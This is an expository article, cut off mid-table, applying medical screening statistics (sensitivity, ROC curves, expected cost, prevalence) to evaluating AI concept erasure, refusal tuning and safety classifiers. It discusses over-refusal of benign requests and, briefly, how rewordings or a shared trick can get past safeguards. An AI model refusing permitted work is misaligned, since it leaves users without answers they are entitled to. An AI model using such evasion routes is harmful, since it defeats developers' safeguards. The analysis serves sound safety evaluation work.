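# Evaluating Concept Removal as a Screening Test: False Positives, False Negatives and Prevalence

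## Concept removal described as a screening test

Concept removal means stopping a generative AI model from producing one kind of content while leaving its other abilities alone. The concept may be nudity, the style of a living painter, or the recipe for a nerve agent. Developers remove concepts from image generators and language models for safety, copyright and privacy reasons. Every method can miss content it should block, and can also block or spoil content it should allow. Medical screening tests make the same two kinds of error, and medicine has an established way of counting them.

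For all the methods, a *removal system* is whatever withholds the concept. A *target request* calls for the removed concept, and the system should stop it. Every other request is benign, and a *benign neighbor* is a benign request that resembles a target request in wording, meaning or appearance. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives this example: "How can I not bomb the test at school?"

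### Three ways to remove a concept

*Erasure* changes how the model generates. An image generator such as Stable Diffusion starts from random noise and clears it away in steps. At each step the model predicts the noise, and the text prompt shifts that prediction. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, turned the shift against itself. They ran a frozen copy of the model twice, once with a prompt such as "Van Gogh" and once with no prompt, and took the difference between the two predictions as the direction in which the painter's style lies. Then they trained a second copy to move the opposite way:

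$$n_{\text{new}}(x, c) = n_{\text{old}}(x) - \eta\,\big(n_{\text{old}}(x, c) - n_{\text{old}}(x)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the partly cleared image at a given step and $c$ is the concept. $n_{\text{old}}$ is the noise that the frozen copy predicts, either with the concept as its prompt or with no prompt, and $n_{\text{new}}$ is the noise that the second copy learns to predict when the prompt names the concept. The number $\eta$ sets how strongly the training pushes the second copy away from the concept. When prompted for a Van Gogh, the edited model should still produce the scene, but not in his style.

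Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, also treat steering a model during image generation, without changing its weights, as a form of erasure. Safe Latent Diffusion, for example, shifts the model's predictions away from unsafe content. Anyone with the model's files can turn such steering off, which is one reason Gandikota and colleagues edited the weights instead.

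*Refusal tuning* is the usual method for language models. The developer trains the model to decline certain requests, such as a request for instructions on making a bomb. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, a paper from OpenAI, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the traditional version as a binary choice in which the model either complies fully or refuses outright. Such training changes when the model shares its knowledge, but may not remove that knowledge.

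An *external classifier* is a separate model that checks the request to the main model, its answer or both, without changing the main model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) trains such classifiers using a written list of allowed and forbidden content, which permits recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas.

### The table and its rates

In medicine, a positive result means that the test found signs of the disease. Here, a *positive* result means that the removal system withheld the concept by refusing the request, blocking it, or producing an output without the concept. The system screens for target requests, which take the place of the disease. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests, of which 100 are target requests and 900 are benign. It stops 90 of the target requests and 45 of the benign ones.

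| | Target requests | Benign requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld (positive) | 90 true positives | 45 false positives | 135 |
| Not withheld (negative) | 10 false negatives | 855 true negatives | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The ten false negatives are *residual harmful outputs*. The 45 false positives are *overblocking*, which language model researchers call over-refusal when the model itself declines. Six rates can be calculated from the four cells.

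| Rate | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of target requests that the system stops | 90/100 = 90% |
| Specificity | share of benign requests that it lets through | 855/900 = 95% |
| False positive rate | share of benign requests that it stops (one minus specificity) | 45/900 = 5% |
| Prevalence | share of all requests that are target requests | 100/1,000 = 10% |
| Positive predictive value | share of stopped requests that were target requests | 90/135 = 66.7% |
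| Negative predictive value | share of passed requests that were benign | 855/865 = 98.8% |

A third of the requests this system stops are harmless, even though its false positive rate is only 5%. The false positive rate is a share of the 900 benign requests, while the one-third figure is a share of the 135 stopped requests. Trevethan (2017), in *Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values*, attributes the common confusion of sensitivity with positive predictive value to an error that logicians call confusion of the inverse. For example, a dog probably has four legs, but it does not follow that an animal with four legs is probably a dog. Sensitivity is the share of harmful requests that the system stops. Positive predictive value is the share of stopped requests that are harmful, and it falls as harmful requests become rarer, even if the system stays the same.

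Overall accuracy, the share of all requests that the system handles correctly, is 94.5% here. This is a poor guide to performance, because a system that never withheld anything would score 90% on the same requests, 900 of which are benign. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) makes the same point about safety predictors generally: when most records are harmless, a predictor can miss much of the risk and still have high accuracy because it classifies the harmless records correctly.

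Published results show why both columns matter. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) reports a test of two open classifiers, Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, as filters on medical questions. Both blocked more than 98% of the harmful queries, so their sensitivities are similar, but Llama Guard also blocked 6.4% of the benign clinical queries and ShieldGemma 1.3%. At those rates, and assuming 98% sensitivity for both, Llama Guard would block about 58 harmless requests in the crowd of 1,000 and ShieldGemma about 12, giving positive predictive values near 63% and 89%.

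Papers on concept erasure often report measures that run in the opposite direction to sensitivity as defined here. Kim and Qi define "Erasure Success Rate" as the share of outputs in which a classifier still finds the erased concept, so sensitivity is one minus that rate. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) reports "target accuracy", how often the edited model still draws the concept it should have lost, and "preserve accuracy", how often it correctly draws everything else. Target accuracy is one minus sensitivity, and preserve accuracy corresponds to specificity. Lower values are therefore better for Erasure Success Rate and target accuracy, while higher values are better for preserve accuracy.

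### Decisions that come before the count

None of the cells can be filled until someone has decided what one case is. It might be a prompt, an output, a conversation or a user. Saha and colleagues generated four images for each of 5,056 prompts, which gives 20,224 outputs to count. Suppose each image of a target concept has a 10% chance of showing it, independently of the others. Per image, sensitivity is 90%. If a prompt counts as stopped only when all four images are clean, it is $0.9^4$, or about 66%. (Images from one prompt tend to fail together, so the real gap would be smaller.)

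The choice of unit also affects how much we can conclude from a test with no errors. Ali, Delhibabu and Nelson (2026), in *BioFirewall*, tested a program that screens plans for editing the human genome, and it refused none of 288 legitimate plans. If the plans are treated as 288 independent trials, the false refusal rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. But the plans came from only three templates, and if each template counts as one trial, the upper bound rises to 63%.

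For a language model, the natural unit of analysis is often larger than a prompt. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the safety checks on Fable 5 review everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a block. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) notes that refusals seldom occur alone. People may see an occasional refusal as caution but a series of them as incompetence. Two systems with the same false positive rate per prompt could therefore be quite different to use if one spreads its refusals across many users and the other concentrates them on the same people.

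Next, someone has to decide which requests are harmful. In medicine, the *reference standard* is the method accepted as settling who has the disease. For concept removal, it is usually a written policy together with the person or model that applies it. Yuan and colleagues had a model label each prompt as benign, dual-use or malicious from its wording alone, and they acknowledge that it leaned towards "malicious" in arguable cases. Dual-use requests have both legitimate and harmful uses, so they don't fit neatly into a two-column table. The evaluator has to assign them to a column or leave them out, and either choice changes the rates.

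The last decision is what to count as withheld. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) grades how much of a request a response fulfils in four steps: none, an alternative that the assistant chose instead, part of what the user asked for, or all of it. "None" counts as a positive and "full" as a negative. The middle grades could count as either, and it seems sensible to treat them differently for target and benign requests, because a partial answer to a target request may already leak the dangerous part, while a partial answer to a benign request may still have failed the user. Fable 5 adds another case, because when its biology classifier fires, the user normally gets an answer from a less capable model, Opus 5. This counts as withholding if the measure is whether Fable 5's own abilities reached the user, but it may not if the measure is whether the user got an answer.

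Refusals are a particular problem when the model being tested is itself the screen. Ali and colleagues asked language models to judge whether protein sequences were hazardous, and how often the models engaged with the task depended heavily on the class of sequence. If a model declined to judge 90 of 100 hazardous sequences and flagged nine of the other ten, its sensitivity would be 90% if refusals were excluded, 9% if they counted as misses, and 99% if they counted as flags. Ali and colleagues recorded refusals, missing calls, technical failures and scored answers separately, so readers can at least recalculate the results.

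All of this assumes that someone has checked the outputs. When there are thousands of images or answers, a program usually does the checking. This program, here called the *scorer*, has its own positives and negatives. *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (2026) tests erasure by generating 100 images of the erased concept and running a detector over them. A positive from the detector means that the concept is present, which is a *negative* for the removal system. If the erased concept is a church and the detector reports one where there is none, the table gains a false negative that the removal system did not commit. If the detector misses a church, measured sensitivity is too high.

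### Where the comparison with medicine strains

Erasure changes the generator, whereas a blood test does not change the patient, so in that respect erasure is closer to treatment than to screening. *ActErase* (2026), which describes a method that erases concepts by redirecting a model's internal activations, reports that the model almost stopped drawing people when the method removed several concepts at once. This happened because the model lost the ability to meet those requests, not because a classifier rejected them. Some of the damage also has no obvious cell in the table. When Saha and colleagues asked a model that had lost "couch" for a blue couch and a potted plant, the blue appeared on the plant.

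The measured sensitivity and false positive rate also depend on what the model could draw before the edit. Gandikota and colleagues erased ten kinds of object, including the cassette player, which the unedited model drew recognizably in only 15.6% of attempts. If every failure to draw a cassette player counts as a successful removal, the unedited model already has a sensitivity of 84.4%. The false positive rate is inflated in the same way, because the unedited model drew the other nine objects recognizably only 78.2% of the time on average. Running the original model on the same prompts and reporting both sets of figures, as Gandikota and colleagues did, shows how much of each rate is due to the edit.

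Users, unlike tumors, react to the test result. Anthropic tells people whose requests Fable 5 has blocked that editing the message before retrying often helps. A false positive therefore sometimes delays a harmless user by only a minute, though the table records it as a lost answer. People with harmful requests can also reword them. Yuan and colleagues show two wordings of a request for the same information about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. OpenAI's o3, a model with refusal training, answered the neutral wording in full and refused the slightly blunter one. Sensitivity measured on one attempt per request is therefore a poor guide to how well the test stops a person willing to make twenty.

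A screening test also reduces differences of degree to a yes or no. Medicine has the same problem when it cuts continuous measurements at a threshold, but the problem is more serious where a false negative can be anything from a stray hint to a complete protocol. OpenAI has moved its training away from the binary choice for this reason. In the method of Yuan and colleagues, each response gets a safety score $s$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, $h \cdot s$. They found that the resulting models' remaining failures were less severe than those of refusal-trained models, an improvement that a table of yes-or-no results would miss.

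The most serious objection to this comparison is that a company's policy partly determines which requests count as harmful, whereas whether a patient has a tumor does not depend on policy. OpenAI's older rule on wrongdoing depended on whether the user was asking for advice or instructions. The newer rule depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harmful action, and it allows a broad overview of how car thieves work. The same question can therefore count as harmful under one rule and not the other. Anthropic goes further and deliberately blocks some requests that it thinks are very likely benign, a band that *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls a safety margin. The company counts these blocks as false positives, but one could equally say that the system did what its designers wanted.

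The objection is weaker than it seems. Trevethan notes that medical writers increasingly say "reference standard" instead of "gold standard", because the supposedly definitive tests can also be open to doubt. Sensitivity and specificity measure only agreement with a chosen referent, so they require the evaluator to fix that referent before counting and say what it is. For policies that judge the answer and not the request, a workable rule is to call something a target request if a full answer to it would break the policy. Requests in the safety margin then count as benign. Blocking them produces false positives that the developer knowingly accepted, and the number of these measures how much benign use was given up for the margin.

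Declaring the choices behind a result lets others check it, but does not make results from different papers comparable. For example, a paper might report that "the system withheld answers to 90 of 100 prompts that the March policy forbids answering in full, with one attempt per prompt and partial answers counted as misses." Someone with a stricter policy can test that claim by relabelling the same transcripts and counting again.

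## Weighing residual harmful outputs against blocked benign requests

Suppose a developer has to choose between two removal systems. System A stops 90% of target requests and 1% of benign ones. System B stops 99% of target requests and 10% of benign ones. B lets through a tenth as many target requests as A but blocks ten times as many benign ones. The right choice depends on how common target requests are, how bad each kind of error is, and whether A and B are different systems or one system at two settings.

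### The ROC curve

Most removal systems can be adjusted to withhold more. A classifier scores each request, and the developer chooses the score above which requests are blocked. An erasure method has an adjustable strength, such as the number $\eta$ in the formula of Gandikota and colleagues. A developer can make a refusal-tuned model refuse more often by rewriting its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's message.

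Turning up such a setting usually raises both sensitivity and the false positive rate. With a classifier, neither rate can fall, because a lower cut-off only adds to the blocked requests, but either can fall with an edited model or a rewritten prompt. A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots the two rates for every setting, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical. Engineers first developed it for radar, and psychologists and doctors adopted it later (Metz, Starr and Lusted, 1976, *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*). The curve runs from the lower left corner, where the system withholds nothing, to the upper right, where it withholds everything. A system that withheld at random would fall on the diagonal between these corners.

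*Applications of ROC Analysis in Diagnostic Image Evaluation* (Metz, 1979) gives a simulated example in which a reader rates 50 diseased and 60 healthy cases from 1 (almost definitely healthy) to 5 (almost definitely diseased). If only the fives count as positive, sensitivity is 44% and the false positive rate is 2%. Counting the fours as well gives 68% and 5%, adding the threes gives 78% and 18%, and adding the twos gives 90% and 50%. These pairs are points on a single ROC curve, since the reader's skill stays the same and only the cutoff changes. If a language model rated requests for harmfulness on such a scale, its ratings would produce a curve in the same way.

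This is why one pair of rates is not enough to judge how good a system is. Metz compares two hypothetical tests that each classify about 87% of 1,200 cases correctly. One detects 140 of the 200 diseased patients and wrongly flags 100 of the 1,000 healthy ones, while the other detects 80 and wrongly flags 40. With one point per test, we can't tell whether both points lie on a single curve, in which case either test could match the other's rates with a different threshold, or the first test has the higher curve and would detect more disease at any false positive rate.

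The same ambiguity affects announcements about AI models. If an update leads a model to refuse fewer harmless requests, the developer may have built a better detector, or may only have moved down the old curve and accepted more misses. *Better Decisions through Science*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan, treats greater accuracy and a more useful balance of errors as separate improvements. Changing the threshold only moves a system along its curve, so reaching a higher curve requires something that better separates harmful requests from harmless ones, such as better training data or more context about what the user wants. Two curves can also cross, and then the better system depends on which part of the curve the developer plans to use.

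The area under the curve is a common summary of the whole curve. Metz and colleagues explain that it equals the chance of picking out the diseased case when shown one diseased and one healthy case together. The area can mislead for a removal system because it includes settings that no developer would use, such as those that block half of all harmless requests.

### Youden's J, d′ and c

Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed a single number for comparing imperfect tests:

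$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1 = \text{sensitivity} - \text{false positive rate}$$

On the ROC plot, $J$ is a point's height above the diagonal. It is 1 for a perfect system and 0 for one that withholds equally often from target and benign requests. System A (0.90 − 0.01) and system B (0.99 − 0.10) both score 0.89, so $J$ doesn't distinguish between them.

Signal detection theory describes the same two rates with a different pair of numbers, one for how well the system tells the requests apart and one for how ready it is to withhold. It treats the system as if each request produced some amount of evidence of being a target request, with the system withholding whenever the evidence passes a threshold. In the usual version, the evidence from benign requests follows a bell curve, and the evidence from target requests follows a second bell curve of the same width, further to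 the right. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(FA), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(FA)\,]$$

$H$ is the hit rate (sensitivity), and $FA$ is the false-alarm rate (false positive rate). The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the center. Half of the curve lies below the center, so $z(0.5) = 0$. Other values are $z(0.9) = 1.28$, $z(0.99) = 2.33$ and $z(0.01) = -2.33$. Discriminability, $d'$, is the distance between the centers of the two bell curves. The criterion, $c$, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centers. The system is biased against withholding when $c$ is positive and toward withholding when $c$ is negative.

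Systems A and B both have $d' = 1.28 + 2.33 = 3.61$, but $c$ is 0.52 for A and −0.52 for B. Under the bell-curve assumption, they could therefore be the same system set at two different thresholds. A threshold halfway between them, at $c = 0$, would stop 96.4% of target requests and 3.6% of benign ones, with a $J$ of 0.93.

Researchers have begun to separate discriminability from criterion in language models. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, found that rewriting the system prompt mostly moved models along their curves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, studied the related decision of whether a situation calls for using a tool. They adjusted models' internal activations to make them readier to say yes, then trained the original models to imitate the adjusted copies. This shifted the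 criterion without significantly changing discriminability. Training on correct answers improved discriminability but also shifted the criterion.

Metz and colleagues warn that $d'$ suits only curves of a particular shape. If one bell curve is wider than the other, $d'$ changes with the threshold, so moving the threshold can look like an improvement in the system. Rates of exactly 0% or 100% make $z$ infinite. The usual correction, adding half a case to the count and one case to the total, is the one Gupta and Tanwisuth take from Stanislaw and Todorov's *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (1999). With this correction, a system that stops 100 of 100 target requests gets $z(H) = 2.58$, while one that stops 1,000 of 1,000 gets 3.29, so a perfect score gives a higher $d'$ on a longer test. Dong and colleagues point out that the zero point of the criterion $c$ depends on the mix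 of examples in the benchmark, which makes values of $c$ from different benchmarks hard to compare.

### Expected cost and the best operating point

None of these measures includes the harm that an error does. Let $\pi$ be prevalence, $S$ sensitivity and $F$ the false positive rate. Let $C_M$ be the cost of a miss and $C_B$ the cost of blocking a benign request, each compared with handling that request correctly. The expected cost per request is

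$$EC = \pi\,(1-S)\,C_M + (1-\pi)\,F\,C_B$$

The first term is the chance that a request is a target request and gets through, multiplied by the harm of a miss. The second is the chance that a request is benign and the system blocks it, multiplied by the harm of a false block. The fuller version in Metz and colleagues also includes the overhead of running the test, which for a removal system would cover computing and delay.

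For the two systems, the formula gives

$$EC_A = 0.10\,\pi\,C_M + 0.01\,(1-\pi)\,C_B$$

$$EC_B = 0.01\,\pi\,C_M + 0.10\,(1-\pi)\,C_B$$

B is cheaper when $0.09\,\pi\,C_M$ is greater than $0.09\,(1-\pi)\,C_B$, that is, when

$$\frac{C_M}{C_B} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

At 1% prevalence the right-hand side is 99. Out of 100,000 requests, 1,000 are target requests. A misses 100 of them and blocks 990 harmless requests, while B misses 10 and blocks 9,900. Choosing B therefore prevents 90 misses but adds 8,910 false blocks, or 99 for each miss prevented. At 0.1% prevalence, B prevents only nine misses and adds 8,991 false blocks, or 999 for each miss prevented. A developer who thinks a miss is as bad as 500 false blocks should therefore choose B at 1% prevalence and A at 0.1%.

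The same reasoning locates the best point on a whole curve. Suppose the developer loosens the threshold slightly, so that the false positive rate rises by $dF$ and sensitivity by $dS$. The extra false blocks cost $(1-\pi)\,C_B\,dF$, and the extra catches save $\pi\,C_M\,dS$. Loosening pays as long as the saving is larger. A well-behaved ROC curve gets flatter towards the upper right, so the saving shrinks until the two amounts are equal:

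$$\frac{dS}{dF} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{C_B}{C_M}$$

The left side is the slope of the curve. When target requests are rare or false blocks are very harmful, the best point is on the steep part at the lower left. It moves toward the flat part at the upper right as misses become more harmful.

If A and B share a bell-curve ROC, the slope at any point is $e^{d'c}$, which is 6.6 at A and 0.15 at B. At 1% prevalence, A is then the best setting on the curve if a miss is about 15 times as bad as a false block, and B is the best if it is about 650 times as bad. A and B are equally good at a ratio of 99, but the threshold halfway between them has an expected loss about 35% lower than either. A developer who can move the threshold should therefore consider settings other than A and B.

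The slope formula also shows that Youden's index assumes a particular cost ratio. On a smooth curve, $J$ is highest where the slope is 1, and that point minimizes expected loss only if $C_M/C_B$ equals $(1-\pi)/\pi$. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, quotes Youden's statement that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives" and shows that this is true only at 50% prevalence. Choosing a threshold by $J$ treats one miss as being as bad as three false positives at 25% prevalence, and one false positive as being as bad as three misses at 75%. Smits finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who would consider a missed lung cancer less serious in men than in women because more men have the disease.

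Benchmarks with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts make this easy to overlook. A threshold that maximizes $J$ on such a benchmark treats the two errors as equally bad. If the developer then uses it on traffic with 0.1% prevalence, the choice implies that one miss is as bad as 999 false blocks, even if the developer's view of the two errors hasn't changed. Smits still accepts $J$ for some screening programs in which a positive result only sends a person to a doctor. The nearest equivalent here is a system that answers a suspicious request with a clarifying question. Giving misses so much weight is easier to defend when a false positive only means that the user has to send one more message.

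### Net benefit and decision curves

Few developers could say exactly how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. Vickers and Elkin (2006), in *Decision curve analysis*, proposed a method that calculates a test's value over a range of such ratios, so developers don't need an exact figure. The method requires only the data from the original test.

Decision curve analysis uses a *threshold probability*, the lowest chance of disease at which a person would want treatment, to express how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's threshold is 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, which means the doctor considers missing a cancer nine times as bad as doing an unnecessary biopsy. Similarly,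 a developer who would block a request only if it had at least a 1% chance of being a target request considers a miss 99 times as bad as a false block.

If $p_t$ is the threshold probability and $w = p_t/(1-p_t)$ is the corresponding odds, then

$$\text{net benefit} = \pi S - (1-\pi)\,F\,w$$

Since $w$ is $C_B/C_M$, net benefit is the expected cost of having no removal system minus the expected cost of having this one, divided by the cost of a miss. Metz and colleagues derived a similar quantity in 1976. The unit is true positives per request, so a net benefit of 0.009 is equivalent to stopping nine target requests in every 1,000 with no false blocks.

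At 1% prevalence, A's net benefit is $0.009 - 0.0099w$ and B's is $0.0099 - 0.099w$. Blocking nothing always has a net benefit of zero. The table gives the values for A, B and blocking everything per 100,000 requests.

| Threshold probability | Cost of a miss, in false blocks | System A | System B | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 790 | −110 | −10,000 |
| 1% | 99 | 890 | 890 | 0 |
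| 0.1% | 999 | 899 | 980 | 901 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 900 | 989 | 990 |

A decision curve plots these values against the threshold probability. For this pair, it has three crossing points. Having no removal system is best if a miss is less than 1.1 times as bad as a false block. A is best when that ratio is between 1.1 and 99, B is best between 99 and 8,910, and blocking everything is best above 8,910. The top row shows that a system with a $J$ of 0.89 can do more harm than good.

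Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, found the same thing in real data. They built a model to predict death from coronary heart disease within 30 years among 4,658 people, about 30% of whom died of it, and chose the cut-off that maximized $J$, a predicted risk of 30.6%. At this cut-off, the model was useful for people whose own threshold was close to 30.6%, but its net benefit soon fell below that of treating everyone or treating no one as the personal threshold moved away from that figure.

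Vickers and colleagues recommend a test when it has the highest net benefit across the whole range of reasonable preferences. A developer who knows only that a miss is as bad as somewhere between 200 and 5,000 false blocks can therefore choose B over A at 1% prevalence. At 0.1% prevalence, the crossing point is 999, which falls inside that range, so the developer can no longer choose on that basis alone.

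### Catastrophes and the price of a miss

The method still requires someone to say roughly how many blocked chemistry questions are as bad as one leaked nerve-agent recipe. Many people would refuse to answer. Herzog (2016), in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions*, notes that health care decision makers are also often unable or reluctant to reveal the ratio behind their thresholds.

Metz and colleagues reply that clinicians cannot avoid such value judgments, because they make them in their everyday decisions, whether or not they write them down. Similarly, a developer who runs A at 1% prevalence when B is available acts as if one miss does less harm than 99 false blocks. That choice implies a weighting but gives no reason to think it is right, and a developer who has never considered the question can hardly defend it.

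A harder problem is that the average harm from a miss may depend almost entirely on events too rare to measure. Suppose an ordinary miss does as much harm as ten false blocks, but one miss in a million leads to a disaster as bad as a billion false blocks. The average miss is then as bad as 1,010 false blocks, and B is the right choice at 1% prevalence. If only one miss in 100 million leads to the disaster, the average falls to 20 and A is the right choice. No experiment could tell these two probabilities apart, and a range of estimates that included both would be too wide to choose between the systems.

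A developer can instead cap the misses and then minimize false blocks under that cap, for example by requiring 99% sensitivity and picking the system that achieves it with the lowest false positive rate. People who disagree about how to weigh a miss against a false block can then still agree on which detector to build. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* sets out the underlying result, which concerns a rule that stops a request when its features are sufficiently more likely among target requests than among benign ones. For any given sensitivity, no other rule has a lower false positive rate. The same rule also minimizes expected loss for any weighting of the two errors, provided the cut-off is chosen to match, so the disagreement affects only the cut-off.

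A cap still implies a cost ratio between residual harmful outputs and blocked benign requests. The next table applies four caps to the bell-curve ROC on which A and B both lie, at 1% prevalence, and uses the slope formula to find the ratio at which each cap would be the best choice.

| Required sensitivity | Misses per 100,000 requests | False positive rate | Implied cost of a miss, in false blocks |
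|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 1% | 15 |
| 95% | 50 | 2.5% | 56 |
| 99% | 10 | 10% | 650 |
| 99.9% | 1 | 30% | 10,000 |

Raising sensitivity from 99% to 99.9% triples the false positive rate and implies weighting a miss, relative to a blocked benign request, about 16 times as heavily as at 99%. Someone who picks 99.9% because it sounds safe should see that weighting first. Confirming 99.9% sensitivity with 95% confidence also takes about 3,000 independent target requests without a miss, ten times as many as for 99%.

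When a miss could be catastrophic, a cap on the number of misses makes more sense than a cap on the rate. If a service can tolerate ten misses a month and receives 1,000 target requests, 99% sensitivity is enough on average. If traffic grows tenfold with the same mix, it needs 99.9%. Such a cap seems better suited to weapons recipes, where nobody can estimate the average harm. For a painter's style or ordinary nudity, errors are frequent and their consequences familiar, so evaluators can compare misses with blocked benign requests under a range of weights and avoid setting an arbitrary limit.

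### Costs that differ between people

In medicine, both kinds of error usually harm the patient, so a doctor can ask which one the patient fears more. Vickers and colleagues contrast a patient with school-age children, who wants to find any lethal cancer early, with one who dislikes invasive procedures. The two can reasonably have different thresholds. In concept removal, a false block harms the user, but a miss often harms a stranger who never used the service. The threshold therefore can't be based on users' preferences alone, although these are good evidence of how much harm a false block does.

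The harm from blocking a benign request varies widely. The question may be idle curiosity, or it may come from a nurse checking whether a dose is lethal. The formula should use the average harm over the benign requests that the system actually blocks. If benign neighbors come mostly from doctors and toxicologists, that average could be well above the average for all benign requests. The harm from a missed target request also varies. Per 100,000 requests, B stops 90 target requests that A lets through. If those are the mildest of the 1,000 target requests, B prevents less additional harm than the average harm per miss suggests.

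The value of stopping a request also depends on what the person does next. Vickers and colleagues make the same point about treatment. If a drug carries a 1% risk of a side effect as bad as a heart attack and prevents a tenth of heart attacks, it is worth taking only when the risk of a heart attack is above 10%. If it prevents a fifth, the threshold drops to 5%. Similarly, if half of the people a removal system stops would find the same information through a search engine, each stop prevents half as much harm on average, and the weight given to a miss should be halved.

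A developer can apply the slope formula separately to each group of users it can tell apart. Suppose target requests make up 1% of anonymous traffic and 0.1% of traffic from verified researchers, and a miss is as bad as 500 false blocks in both groups. B is then better for anonymous users and A for researchers. A developer can also vary the threshold by topic, as Anthropic does with its safety margin for biology. People with harmful aims may try to join the group with the looser threshold. If enough succeed, prevalence in that group rises and the looser threshold is no longer right.

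### Misses with a common cause

Expected loss depends on the average number of misses, not on how they cluster. If B misses 1% of 1,000 target requests and the misses are independent, about ten requests get through, and usually between four and seventeen. If instead there is one chance in 100 that somebody has found a phrase that always defeats the system and that everyone uses it, and there are otherwise no misses, the average is still ten, but either all 1,000 requests get through or none do.

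Whether the clustering matters depends on how the harms of individual misses combine. Metz and colleagues caution against simply adding harms when death is at stake, since a person can die only once, but they consider addition a good approximation when the risks are small. If the first leaked copy of a recipe does nearly all the damage, clustered misses are preferable, because they carry a 1% chance of disaster, while independent misses make disaster nearly certain. If the harm grows faster than the number of leaks, perhaps because the police can deal with ten incidents but not a thousand, clustering is worse. The remedy in both cases is to assign a harm value to the total number of misses rather than to each miss separately.

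Repetition is a bigger problem for the estimate of sensitivity itself. A fixed set of test prompts contains each method of evasion a fixed number of times, but people who discover one that works will use it again and tell others. Suppose all of B's misses come from one trick, which appears in 1% of the target requests in the test. If the trick spreads to 30% of target requests in use, B's sensitivity falls to 70% and its $J$ to 0.60. B is then worse than A on both rates if the trick doesn't work on A. A cap offers some protection if the developer applies it to each known method of evasion separately, so that a system must stop 99% of requests that use even the most effective one, but it can't cover methods nobody has found yet.

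Shared causes of error also determine whether a second layer of defense is worth having. Suppose a developer runs two classifiers, each with A's rates, and blocks a request if either one flags it. If their errors are independent, only 1% of target requests get past both, and about 2% of benign requests are blocked. The pair has B's sensitivity with a fifth of its false blocks, which puts it well above the curve that A and B share. If every trick that gets past one classifier also gets past the other, but their false positives are still independent, sensitivity stays at 90% while false blocks roughly double. Each classifier's own rates are the same in both cases, so the evaluator has to run both on the same requests and count how often they miss the same one.

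## How the share of harmful requests changes the result

When a removal system blocks something, it can be right 94% of the time in a test and 2% of the time on real traffic, even if its sensitivity and false positive rate stay the same. This is because its positive predictive value also depends on prevalence.

### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Let $\pi$ again be prevalence, $S$ sensitivity and $F$ the false positive rate. The chance that a request is a target request and the system stops it is $\pi S$. The chance that it is benign and the system stops it is $(1-\pi)F$. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the harmful part of that total:

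$$PPV = \frac{\pi S}{\pi S + (1-\pi)F}$$

Bayes' rule converts the chance that the system stops a harmful request into the chance that a stopped request is harmful.

Suppose a system has 95% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate. XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, so 44% of its prompts are harmful. The table shows what the system would do with 100,000 requests if the harmful share were the same as in XSTest, and with 100,000 requests from traffic in which 1% or 0.1% are harmful.

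| Setting | Target requests stopped | Target requests missed | Benign requests stopped | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test set, 44% harmful | 42,222 | 2,222 | 2,778 | 94% |
| Traffic, 1% harmful | 950 | 50 | 4,950 | 16% |
| Traffic, 0.1% harmful | 95 | 5 | 4,995 | 1.9% |

Misses also become rarer as the share of harmful requests falls. *Implications of the impact of prevalence on test thresholds and outcomes* points out, using tuberculosis as its example, that the absolute numbers of missed cases and of healthy people treated depend on prevalence, however accurate the test is. At 0.1% prevalence, out of every 100,000 requests, this system misses five harmful ones and blocks almost 5,000 harmless ones.

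The arithmetic is easier in odds. Dividing the stopped target requests by the stopped benign ones gives

$$\frac{PPV}{1-PPV} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\times\frac{S}{F}$$

The left side is the odds that a stopped request is harmful. The first factor on the right is the odds before the system screens the request, and $S/F$ is the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more often the system stops a target request than a benign one. Here it is 19. At 1% prevalence the odds start at 1 to 99, and if the system stops the request they rise to 19 to 99, a probability of about 16%.

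The same equation gives the likelihood ratio that a system needs. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates it for tools that predict whether a defendant awaiting trial will be arrested for a violent offense. At 1% prevalence, a flag is right at least half the time only if the likelihood ratio is at least 99. Published evidence puts these tools' likelihood ratios at roughly 2 to 6. The top two rows below are Pollanen's, and the others come from the same formula.

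| Prevalence | Ratio needed for 25% PPV | For 50% PPV | For 90% PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
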